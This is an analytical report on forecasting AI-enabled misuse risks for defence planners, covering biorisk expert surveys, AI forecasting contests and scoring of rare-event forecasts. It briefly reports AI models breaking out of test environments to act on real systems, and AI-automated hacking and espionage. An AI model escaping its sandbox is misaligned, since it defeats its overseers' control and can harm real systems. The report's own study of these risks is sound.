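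Britain set up its own internal tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) describes civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies forecasting, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a given date. In its first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, and about 200 took part regularly each month. These figures don't show whether the platform still operates on that scale.

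Participants in Cosmic Bazaar could use only public information, so people with different security clearances could work on the same question. Their forecasts can also be compared with those of analysts who have secret sources. If the analysts' forecasts on a question are no more accurate, the secret information probably isn't adding much.

### Words or numbers

Intelligence agencies have traditionally expressed probability in words. In 1951 a US estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Agencies have since defined their probability terms as numerical ranges.

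| British term | Meaning | US term | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote chance | Up to 5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more | Almost certain | 95–99% |

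These scales work tolerably well for everyday political questions but are nearly useless for catastrophic misuse, where almost every estimate falls in the top row of the table. An annual risk of 0.3% and one of 1.5% are both a "remote chance" in British usage, so the risk could grow fivefold without an analyst having to describe it differently.

Analysts can also score numerical forecasts. To calculate a Brier score for "realistic possibility", they would first have to decide what probability the phrase means. A figure can still be falsely precise, so an analyst should give a range with it.

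### The 2025 biorisk study

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is the main result of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a July 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. The researchers recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Of the experts, 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory work, and 78% held a doctorate. Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then how it would change in thirteen scenarios in which AI had passed some test by early 2026.

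The median expert's starting estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which tests troubleshooting of experiments. Some other capabilities led to similar increases, and the generalists' answers were much like the experts'.

Most participants expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. But when the researchers and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the team by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, answering long questions about biological threats.

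The experts' estimate of the risk is not necessarily 1.5% now, although the two medians are arithmetically consistent. If a forecaster gives AI a probability *c* of passing the test in time, their overall estimate must be at least *c* × 1.5%, so an estimate of 0.3% implies that *c* is at most 20%. A forecaster who then learned that AI had passed would, on their own stated view, move to 1.5%.

However, people don't necessarily update as they said they would. Respondents may have expected a model that passed the test in 2032 to be far more capable in other ways than o3 was, and decided on seeing o3 that the test meant less than they had thought. A later survey by the same institute suggests something like this. After o3 had passed, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a very similar question about 2028, and the median was still 0.3% (*How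 Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The comparison is loose, since the two groups differed and some respondents may not have heard about o3. Still, a ministry should be wary of assuming that experts have made an update they only said they would make.

Experts in the study also estimated the effect of defences. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if frontier models were also required to stay closed and resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if major economies legally required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together, the two measures removed about nine-tenths of the forecast increase. But no government has stopped developers from publishing capable open-weight models, so the 0.4% estimate assumes a rule that does not exist.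 DNA screening seems the more practical measure, since a supplier can refuse a suspicious order whichever model the customer used.

The median forecasts hide wide disagreement. In Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of respondents put the annual risk at 0.005% or lower and a quarter put it at 1% or higher, a 200-fold gap. The median of 0.3% is a fair summary of the group, but many respondents would reject it.

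### Cyber and other harm

The institute's 2026 panel considered a broader kind of disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event does occur, experts put the chance that it happens by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying the two expert medians gives roughly a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

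The causes that forecasters mentioned most were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower, alongside transport accidents. The 62% is therefore not a forecast of misuse, and a planner can't tell from it how much of the danger comes from an adversary.

The panel's forecasts of cybercrime are more relevant here, and they are much easier to check because the FBI publishes victims' reported losses each year. Those losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, about double the 2022 figure.

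| Year | Median forecast if AI progress is slow | Median forecast if AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | $25bn | $31bn |
| 2028 | $35bn | $50bn |
| 2031 | $46bn | $70bn |

Experts expected losses to more than double by 2031 if AI progressed slowly, and to be about 50% higher still if it progressed rapidly. In the rapid case, they saw a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute defined slow progress as AI that remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress as AI that matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030. The FBI figures include much fraud that involves no AI, and they miss victims who don't report. They also leave out espionage and sabotage, which matter more to a defence ministry than stolen money.

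### Why an opinion survey is different

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 survey of national security professionals, also contains probabilities, but most of its results can't be scored. It collected answers from 111 people between April and July. Of these, 87% were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. When ranking threats from advanced AI, 72% of respondents put misuse by adversaries in their top three, a higher share than for any other threat.

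The ranking is useful because it comes from people who write threat assessments and respond to attacks. But it contains no date or threshold, so no event could show that it was wrong. Misuse could be everyone's greatest worry even as it became less likely, if the other risks were falling faster.

The survey did ask for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Some of that spread may come from respondents interpreting the question differently. In July and August 2026, companies disclosed several cases in which AI models had broken out of their test environments and acted on real systems. One respondent might count these cases as AI operating outside human control, while another might count only a lasting, worldwide loss of control. Without a rule for what counts, both could claim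 to have been right.

People already concerned about AI were also probably more likely to answer, because the organisers invited 350 people through their professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, funded the survey. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the sample isn't representative. They published only anonymous totals, so outsiders couldn't score individual respondents even on questions with a clear answer.

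A survey can still gather forecasts that can be scored, as the biorisk study did. The same 111 people could have estimated the chance that CISA would report an AI-run intrusion into a federal agency before the end of 2026. CISA's warning of 30 November would have provided evidence to settle the question, and the organisers could have learned whose judgement to trust on the next one.

### AI systems as forecasters

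A ministry with hundreds of such questions may not need people to answer all of them. ForecastBench is a running contest between AI systems and people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters, the first to tie with them in the contest. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected parity for November.

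Cassi's forecasting system, for example, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is old or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts, and another reviews their reasoning and gives the final probability.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024 and come from superforecasters who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the field's best experiment, the IARPA tournament, supports the complaint, since teams beat individuals there. The Forecasting Research Institute concedes that its comparison grows less reliable with time and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

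Another complaint is that the systems copy market prices. On some ForecastBench questions, they can see the current price in a prediction market, and one older model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that matched those prices almost exactly. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found that none of 527 entrants had clearly beaten the price by August, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters' median hadn't either, so this is a weak argument for preferring people. Copying matters more for defence, because there may be no market on the question a ministry cares about, and a system that has learned to rely on prices would have none to use.

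Metaculus offers a cleaner test, with current human forecasters whose answers the AI systems couldn't see. From January to April 2026, ten professionals and a team of the ten best AI systems answered 99 of the same questions. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, which chance could easily explain. A year earlier the lead had been 20 points. On yes-or-no questions, the scoring formula is:

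score = 100 × ln(AI team's probability for what happened ÷ professionals' probability for it)

A 20-point lead means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability, in relative terms, than the AI team did. By 2026 the difference was about 1%. People still took nine of the top ten individual places, but the AI systems in that tournament used models such as GPT-5.4, which developers have since surpassed, so the remaining gap has probably narrowed further.

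A ministry can now reasonably use AI forecasts as a first estimate for questions that resolve within months and on which there is plenty of public information. It can rerun the forecasts every day and have analysts look into sudden changes. Neither contest tests forecasts of attacks with no precedent, so an AI's probability for such an attack deserves no more trust than an expert's.

### What a forecast can do for a decision

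The simplest use is a trigger. In the hypothetical port described earlier, being able to run on paper cut the damage from a successful attack from $50m to $10m. If the arrangements cost $1m a year, they are worth buying when:

probability of a successful attack × $40m > $1m

The trigger is therefore a probability of 2.5% a year, assuming the attackers don't move to another port. If officials agree on it beforehand, they can't easily raise it later just because the budget is tight. If the arrangements take eighteen months to set up, the ministry should tie the decision to the capability question, because forecasts of actual harm may rise too late for it to prepare.

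The trigger also shows which disagreements matter. If one forecaster estimates 3% and another 12%, the ministry should buy in either case and needn't settle the disagreement. If they estimate 1% and 4%, whether to buy depends on which forecaster is right, so it's worth paying for better information.

Experts can likewise say in advance how a result would change their estimates. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to imagine that someone repeated the Active Site laboratory trial with newer models. If 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, against 5% without it, the median estimate of the annual risk of a major outbreak would be 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A government could decide how to respond to each result before anyone runs the trial. The 2025 trial found less benefit from AI than most had predicted. Of the 65 people who answered again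 afterwards, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Forecasts can also help rank defences. Experts in the biorisk study estimated that the two measures would cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, from 1.25% to 0.4%. Since the epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, the measures would avoid at least 850 expected deaths each year. Officials can compare this with the benefit of spending the same money on vaccines or hospitals. The figure is only as reliable as the experts' guesses, but officials already make such guesses when they fund one defence over another, usually without recording them.

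Finally, forecasts can show what a disagreement is about. Parry and colleagues had everyone's predictions for the trial, so they could check whether the people who gave a high risk of an outbreak were the ones who thought laboratory work was easy. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not far below the whole group's 0.3%, and the middle half of their estimates still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. Different views about novices' laboratory skills therefore explain only a small part of the spread. Most of it must come from other questions, such as how many people would try to start an epidemic and how often a laboratory accident might cause one. A ministry that wants the experts to agree more closely would probably learn more by studying those questions than by paying for another trial.

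## How accurate have forecasts of this kind been?

Nobody can yet score a forecast about an epidemic in 2028, but researchers have scored many forecasts on related subjects: world affairs, military technology, the progress of AI, and the results of a trial of how much AI helps novices in a laboratory. Accuracy varies so much between subjects that a ministry should ask which ones a forecaster has predicted accurately before.

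### Security officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, all studying at defence colleges. Between 2015 and 2023 they made over 60,000 estimates of the chance that a statement was true. Most of the statements concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. About 2,500 of the estimates were forecasts, such as the chance of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the end of 2022.

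Statements that the officials considered 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. Those they considered 95% likely were true 62% of the time, compared with about 85% for the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project. Even when the officials were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were at least as overconfident in their forecasts as in their answers to factual questions.

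The officials' average Brier score (the average squared error of their probabilities) was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The statements they thought likelier were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge. An official who says 90% about statements that are true 57% of the time scores 0.35, whereas saying 57% would score 0.25.

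The officials also leaned towards false positives, which means they tended to believe false statements. Friedman tested this by asking half of a group one question and the other half its opposite. For example, one half estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they came to 110%. An assessor who asks only "how likely is it that this group used AI?" will therefore tend to get too high an answer. If half a panel answers 65% to that question and the other half answers 45% to "how likely is it that this group didn't use AI?", scaling the two answers to add up to 100% lowers the estimate from 65% to 59%.

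Some officials, chosen at random, spent two minutes before the survey reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average score was 0.274, against 0.291 for those who hadn't read it (lower is better), almost entirely because they were less certain. That is a worthwhile improvement for two minutes of reading, but they still scored worse than someone who always says 50%. Each official took only one survey, so the study can't show whether the effect lasts.

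These were quick answers without research. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* reports that Friedman has found similar biases in students and financial professionals, so the problem may lie more in quick judgement than in the security profession. Formal analysis can be underconfident instead. Friedman cites a study that found this in 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, and suggests that an organisation's procedures may overcorrect for its members' intuitions. A minister should be more suspicious of a 90% estimate given in conversation than of one in a reviewed report.

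Correcting every estimate with Friedman's figures would also be a mistake. Statements that the officials gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time, but his survey used statements about ordinary matters, and many of them were true. That result doesn't justify raising an estimated 10% chance of a biological attack to 32%.

### The intelligence agencies' prediction market

US intelligence agencies have run an internal prediction market in which analysts trade with points instead of money. In 2018 two researchers compared its accuracy with that of the agencies' written reports. They turned statements from 41 reports into 99 questions and posted them on the market. The reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each report implied. On average, the market's probabilities differed from the outcomes by 30 percentage points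 and the reports' by 42.

*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019), a commentary by a Canadian defence researcher, disputes what this comparison shows. The five readers gave their own forecasts just before reading each report, and their interpretations of the reports correlated strongly with those forecasts (0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). The forecasts attributed to the reports were therefore partly the readers' own. Mandel reanalysed the data with Brier scores.

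| Source of the forecast | Average Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own view before the report | 0.194 |
| Readers' interpretation of the report | 0.252 |
| Readers' own view after the report | 0.150 |

Five people working alone matched the market. After reading the reports, they may have beaten it, though the difference could be due to chance. The result also depended on who the readers were, because their individual averages ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. Mandel concludes that this study can't settle whether markets are useful. A fairer test would give the same questions to the market and to analysts working in their usual way.

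The study does provide good evidence that the reports were vague. At least two readers interpreted the same report for 83 of the questions, and on 22 of these their interpretations differed by 50 percentage points or more. A report that one official reads as 20% and another as 70% is of little use for making decisions. The probabilities from both the market and the reports were also generally too high. Only four of the 15 events that the market put at 60–80% occurred, and only eight of the 24 that the reports put in that range. This fits the bias towards false positives that Friedman found.

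### Military technology

Forecasts of military technology seem to have done much better. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti gathered predictions for around 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and an adventure novel. They extracted 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided", and had ten senior US Army scientists judge them.

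A prediction counted as entirely true if, by 2020, some technologically advanced country had built the system and qualified it in tests, offered it for sale, or used it in operations, even experimentally. The scientists could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76, and 81% of the statements were at least half right. Kott and Perconti also counted 89% as pointing towards research that was still active and had made significant advances. That last measure is generous because it can include weapons that remain unfinished after 25 years.

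| Type of technology | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Sensing and information collection | 0.95 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons against targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons against targets in sight | 0.50 |

The information technologies in the top three rows averaged 0.87 and the physical ones 0.65. An earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 found a similar gap. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than 50% of the rest.

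In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, Kott and Perconti (2025) told a NATO audience that accuracy was "76% or better". The study scored only technologies that somebody had predicted, so this figure does not show how many of the important new technologies forecasters foresaw. If forecasters list ten technologies and eight appear, they score 80%, even if twenty important ones appeared in that time and they foresaw only 40% of them. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this as a profound limitation. It matters especially to defence ministries, which have most to fear from weapons that nobody predicted.

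The test was also lenient about timing, because a system ready in 2001 counted as much as one ready in 2019. In another study, which required the date to be roughly right, only 14% of technology forecasts succeeded at horizons of more than ten years. Kott and Perconti's scoring was harsh in one respect, because they turned "this may be possible if the research succeeds" into "this will be available". They also left out nuclear, chemical and biological warfare, so their 76% figure doesn't cover the attacks that worry assessors most.

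### AI progress

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions about threats to humanity and how fast AI would improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

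| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters did worse on all four, but these failures aren't independent, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have missed them all. Across all the resolved questions, which also covered weapons, energy and climate, the two groups were about equally accurate.

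The forecasters weren't pessimistic about technology in general either. They greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes a year and the experts' was 0.60 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat a very simple formula that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and predicting no change does well on those. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still didn't beat the formula that extended the trend.

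More recent forecasts have also often underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself predicted in August 2025 that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

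Todd blames part of his error on projecting scores linearly. If a score has gone from 5% to 10% in six months, adding five points every six months gives 20% a year later, while doubling every six months gives 40%. He also didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the forecasts 421 people made for the end of 2025 were mostly close, so "almost everyone" is too strong.

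| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

The organisers recruited most of these forecasters through posts on X and an AI newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Progress was fast, as they expected, which is some evidence for their view of AI but doesn't show that they are better forecasters in general. Their largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark that matters most for misuse. Epoch AI suggests that some hadn't extended the existing trend, and that many thought companies would avoid reporting scores that made their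 models look dangerous.

Other forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. Two of the people behind it, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Todd still counts it among the most accurate forecasts, and its error is smaller than that of a forecast that expected a result 28 years later than it came.

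### Two published warnings about misuse

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the 2018 report from the Oxford workshop, gave no probabilities and mostly described what could happen within about five years. The January 2024 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) covered two years and used the British probability terms. Neither consists of properly defined forecasting questions, so checking them against events takes some judgement.

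| Warning | Deadline | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford: fake voices and video for fraud and propaganda | Early 2023 | Correct. Fraudsters imitated an executive's voice in 2019, and a fake video in 2022 showed Ukraine's president telling troops to surrender |
| Oxford: personalised phishing messages produced in bulk | Early 2023 | Borderline. Cheap chatbots that write such messages well arrived in late 2022 |
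| Oxford: AI that automates hacking | Early 2023 | Too early. The first large case that a developer reported dates from September 2025 |
| Oxford: terrorists using self-driving vehicles to deliver explosives or cause crashes | Early 2023 | No publicly known case |
| NCSC: attackers analyse stolen data faster | January 2026 | Correct. Extortionists used Claude for this in 2025 |
| NCSC: AI probably adds to the ransomware threat | January 2026 | Unclear. Recorded ransom payments fell by about a third in 2024 |
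| NCSC: finding flaws and moving through networks still depend on human experts, and any gain is limited | January 2026 | Wrong about the size of the gain by September 2025 |

Both documents' forecasts were more accurate about techniques than about timing, and they erred in opposite directions on automated hacking. The Oxford group expected it more than two years too early, while the NCSC expected people to remain essential a few months longer than they did. The NCSC was right that already capable groups would benefit first, since a state apparently sponsored the 2025 espionage campaign.

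The NCSC's most confident judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks. That is probably true, and cybercrime losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025. But nobody knows how much of the increase AI caused, and the judgement was unlikely to be proved wrong partly because it was vague. One of the most specific and useful claims turned out to be the least accurate.

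Like the military forecasts, the Oxford report barely covered what is now one of the largest concerns, that AI could help someone make a pathogen. It dealt with digital, physical and political security, so a ministry that built its testing programme around it in 2018 would have prepared for fake videos and drones but probably not for biological threats.

### Predicting the Active Site trial

Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial before anyone knew them. This is one of the few cases in which forecasters estimated how much AI would help novices with dangerous skills and a controlled experiment then measured the effect. Each forecast below is the median predicted share of trial participants who would complete all three core tasks.

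| Forecasters | With the internet only | With AI models as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 30 biosecurity experts | Between the other groups | Between the other groups |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists knew the most about the work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the result. They may have forgotten how hard these procedures are for a beginner, although the survey can't confirm that explanation. The order of the groups is also uncertain, because none of the differences that Parry and colleagues tested was statistically significant. The closest was between the virologists' forecasts for the group with AI and everyone else's, which had about a 6.5% probability of arising by chance. When they repeatedly resampled the answers, the same order appeared in more than three-quarters of the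 samples. Ten of the 15 most accurate respondents were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist.

The trial's organisers had also expected much higher success rates, even after consulting experts and running a pilot. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments too, so the error may have little to do with AI.

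Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Asking people who haven't used a tool how useful it would be is therefore a poor way to estimate uplift, and an expert panel can easily end up doing that.

Respondents answered again three months later, after learning the results and seeing one another's forecasts. Their median estimate of outbreak risk fell only slightly, to 0.2% a year. Among the 15 best predictors, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Six of them lowered their estimates, eight kept them and one raised them. The answers also moved closer together, but this doesn't prove that they became more accurate, because people who see each other's figures often converge whether or not the group is right.

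The medians for imaginary future trials (0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeed, 0.7% if 25% do, 1.3% if half do) help explain why the change was so small. They lie close to a straight line:

annual risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02% × (percentage of novices who succeed)

On this rough reading, about two-thirds of the 0.3% risk comes from laboratory accidents, trained scientists and states, none of which the trial measured. The rest comes from novices using AI, so a fivefold increase in their success would only slightly more than double the estimated risk.

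The respondents also predicted what a repeat of the trial would find. Their median forecast for the success rate of the group with AI was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of the answers for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given that chance alone could easily give a group of 77 people a result anywhere from 2% to 13%, even if the true success rate were exactly 7%.

### Underestimated on benchmarks, overestimated in the laboratory?

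These results suggest that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much it will help novices with laboratory work. In the 2025 biorisk study, most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test only after 2030, but a model did so within months. A few months later, the Active Site trial found far less success than forecasters expected. If this pattern holds generally, a ministry should expect capability scores to rise faster than its advisers predict, and physical misuse to follow more slowly.

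Several sets of forecasts support the conclusion about benchmarks, with the exceptions that Epoch AI found. The conclusion about laboratory work rests on one trial with nine successes. Forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed. If the true success rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 of the 77 people should have completed the tasks, but only four did. Even if the rate had been 16%, as the superforecasters predicted, the chance of four or fewer successes would have been less than 1%.

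It is less clear whether they overestimated the *uplift*. The medians for all 77 respondents imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 2.3 (27% ÷ 12%), which is near the top of the trial's confidence interval but still within it (the upper limit is 2.6). But the medians also imply a gain of 15 percentage points, and a rough calculation from the trial's figures puts the largest plausible gain at about seven. Part of the error was that forecasters thought the work was easier than it is, with or without AI.

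One result in the Epoch AI survey seems to point the other way. The median respondent gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Under OpenAI's rules, a "high" rating could mean that a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI concludes that forecasters underestimated uplift. But OpenAI first applied the higher level as a precaution, saying it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice this much. The forecasters misjudged OpenAI's decision, but they may not have underestimated how much the model could actually help.

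Other evidence suggests that the pattern is not just an accident of one trial. Kott and Perconti found that predictions about physical technologies failed more often than those about information technologies, and forecasters in the 2022 tournament overestimated carbon-capture machines and underestimated AI. A written test requires only the right answers, but growing a virus also takes materials, time and manual skill, and a lack of any of these can hold a novice back. Zhang and colleagues found that AI had a large effect when the whole task was done on a computer. Novices with AI scored 28% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with 5% for those without it.

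The comparison is limited because a novice's skill isn't a weapons programme. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that bad advice caused part of the trouble in the trial, and the models of 2026 give better advice. If wrong answers were the main obstacle, laboratory results could start to follow benchmark scores, and the people who predicted 7% for 2026 would have made the usual mistake of underestimating how fast AI improves. If the obstacle was the work itself, 7% may be about right. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, so a planner should prepare for both until someone repeats it.

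## Why is a forecast of a rare attack so hard to validate?

Repeating the laboratory trial would show within months whether 7% was a good forecast of novices' success. Forecasts of an actual attack can't be checked so quickly, because most years pass without an attack no matter which forecaster is right.

Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly risk of a catastrophic biological attack at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. They give a quiet year probabilities of 99.7% and 98.5%, so each quiet year favours the lower estimate by a factor of only:

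0.997 ÷ 0.985 ≈ 1.012

Someone who starts out undecided between annual attack probabilities of 0.3% and 1.5%, and wants odds of 20 to 1 before dismissing the higher estimate, needs about 250 consecutive years without an attack. Even if 0.3% is right, the chance of such a run is slightly under half. A single attack would multiply the odds in favour of 1.5% by five (1.5% ÷ 0.3%), cancelling the evidence from about 130 years without one.

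Brier scores hardly separate the two forecasters either.

| | Forecast of 0.3% | Forecast of 1.5% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score in a quiet year | 0.000009 | 0.000225 |
| Score in a year with an attack | 0.994 | 0.970 |
| Expected score if the true risk is 0.3% | 0.002991 | 0.003135 |
| Expected score if the true risk is 1.5% | 0.014919 | 0.014775 |

The wrong forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by 0.000144, the square of the gap between the two forecasts. Saying 55% about a fair coin worsens the expected score by 17 times as much. An average over many questions can therefore hide skill at judging rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips averages 0.125.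 One who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the coin-flip questions gets a better average, about 0.1.

A forecast of a rare event can be validated if there are enough chances to observe the event. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a 2025 paper, uses small tests to estimate how often a model will produce unusual outputs once it is in use. Developers can check these estimates because an output that appears once in a million queries will appear about a hundred times in a hundred million. A ministry can sometimes gain data in a similar way by combining records from many sites. Forty ports provide 250 port-years of data in just over six years, provided that their risks are similar and independent. A ministry can't do this for a worldwide epidemic because there is only one world to observe.

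### Scores that reward the wrong forecaster

In 1884 John Park Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, reported that more than 96% of his tornado predictions had been correct. Critics soon replied that he would have done better by always predicting "no tornado", which would have been right 98.2% of the time. Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, argue that Finley was skilful all the same. He predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes and gave false alarms on 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one. The Peirce skill score, which they recommend for rare and severe events, subtracts the second rate from the first:

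28/51 − 72/2,752 ≈ 0.52

Always predicting "no tornado" scores 0, but the score can be calculated only if some tornadoes occur. The same applies to attacks. With none on record, the first fraction is 0 ÷ 0, and with one, it can only be 0 or 1. Ferro (2007), a meteorologist, warns that as events become rarer, most measures of forecast quality shrink to trivial values and are more affected by chance.

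Judging forecasters only after a disaster favours those who exaggerate the risk. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated one forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information and another who always predicted far too high. Their average errors over all cases were 0.64 and 2.51, but on the highest 5% of outcomes the exaggerator had the lower error, 1.16 against 1.35. An inquiry after an attack looks only at such cases, so someone who had predicted an attack every year would seem prescient. Forecasters may also fear being blamed for not giving a warning. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for not warning the public of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, though the supreme court later acquitted the scientists.

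### Prevention and conditions that never occur

A forecast of an attack is hard to validate if it prompts people to prevent the attack. If a forecaster warns a ministry of a 20% chance of an attack on a port, the ministry might improve the port's defences and cut the chance to 2%. If no attack comes, the forecaster's squared error is 0.04, while a colleague who dismissed the danger and said 2% gets a better score of 0.0004. The year-2000 computer bug raised a similar problem. Organisations spent years repairing software and few serious failures followed, so people still disagree about whether the repairs worked or the warnings were exaggerated.

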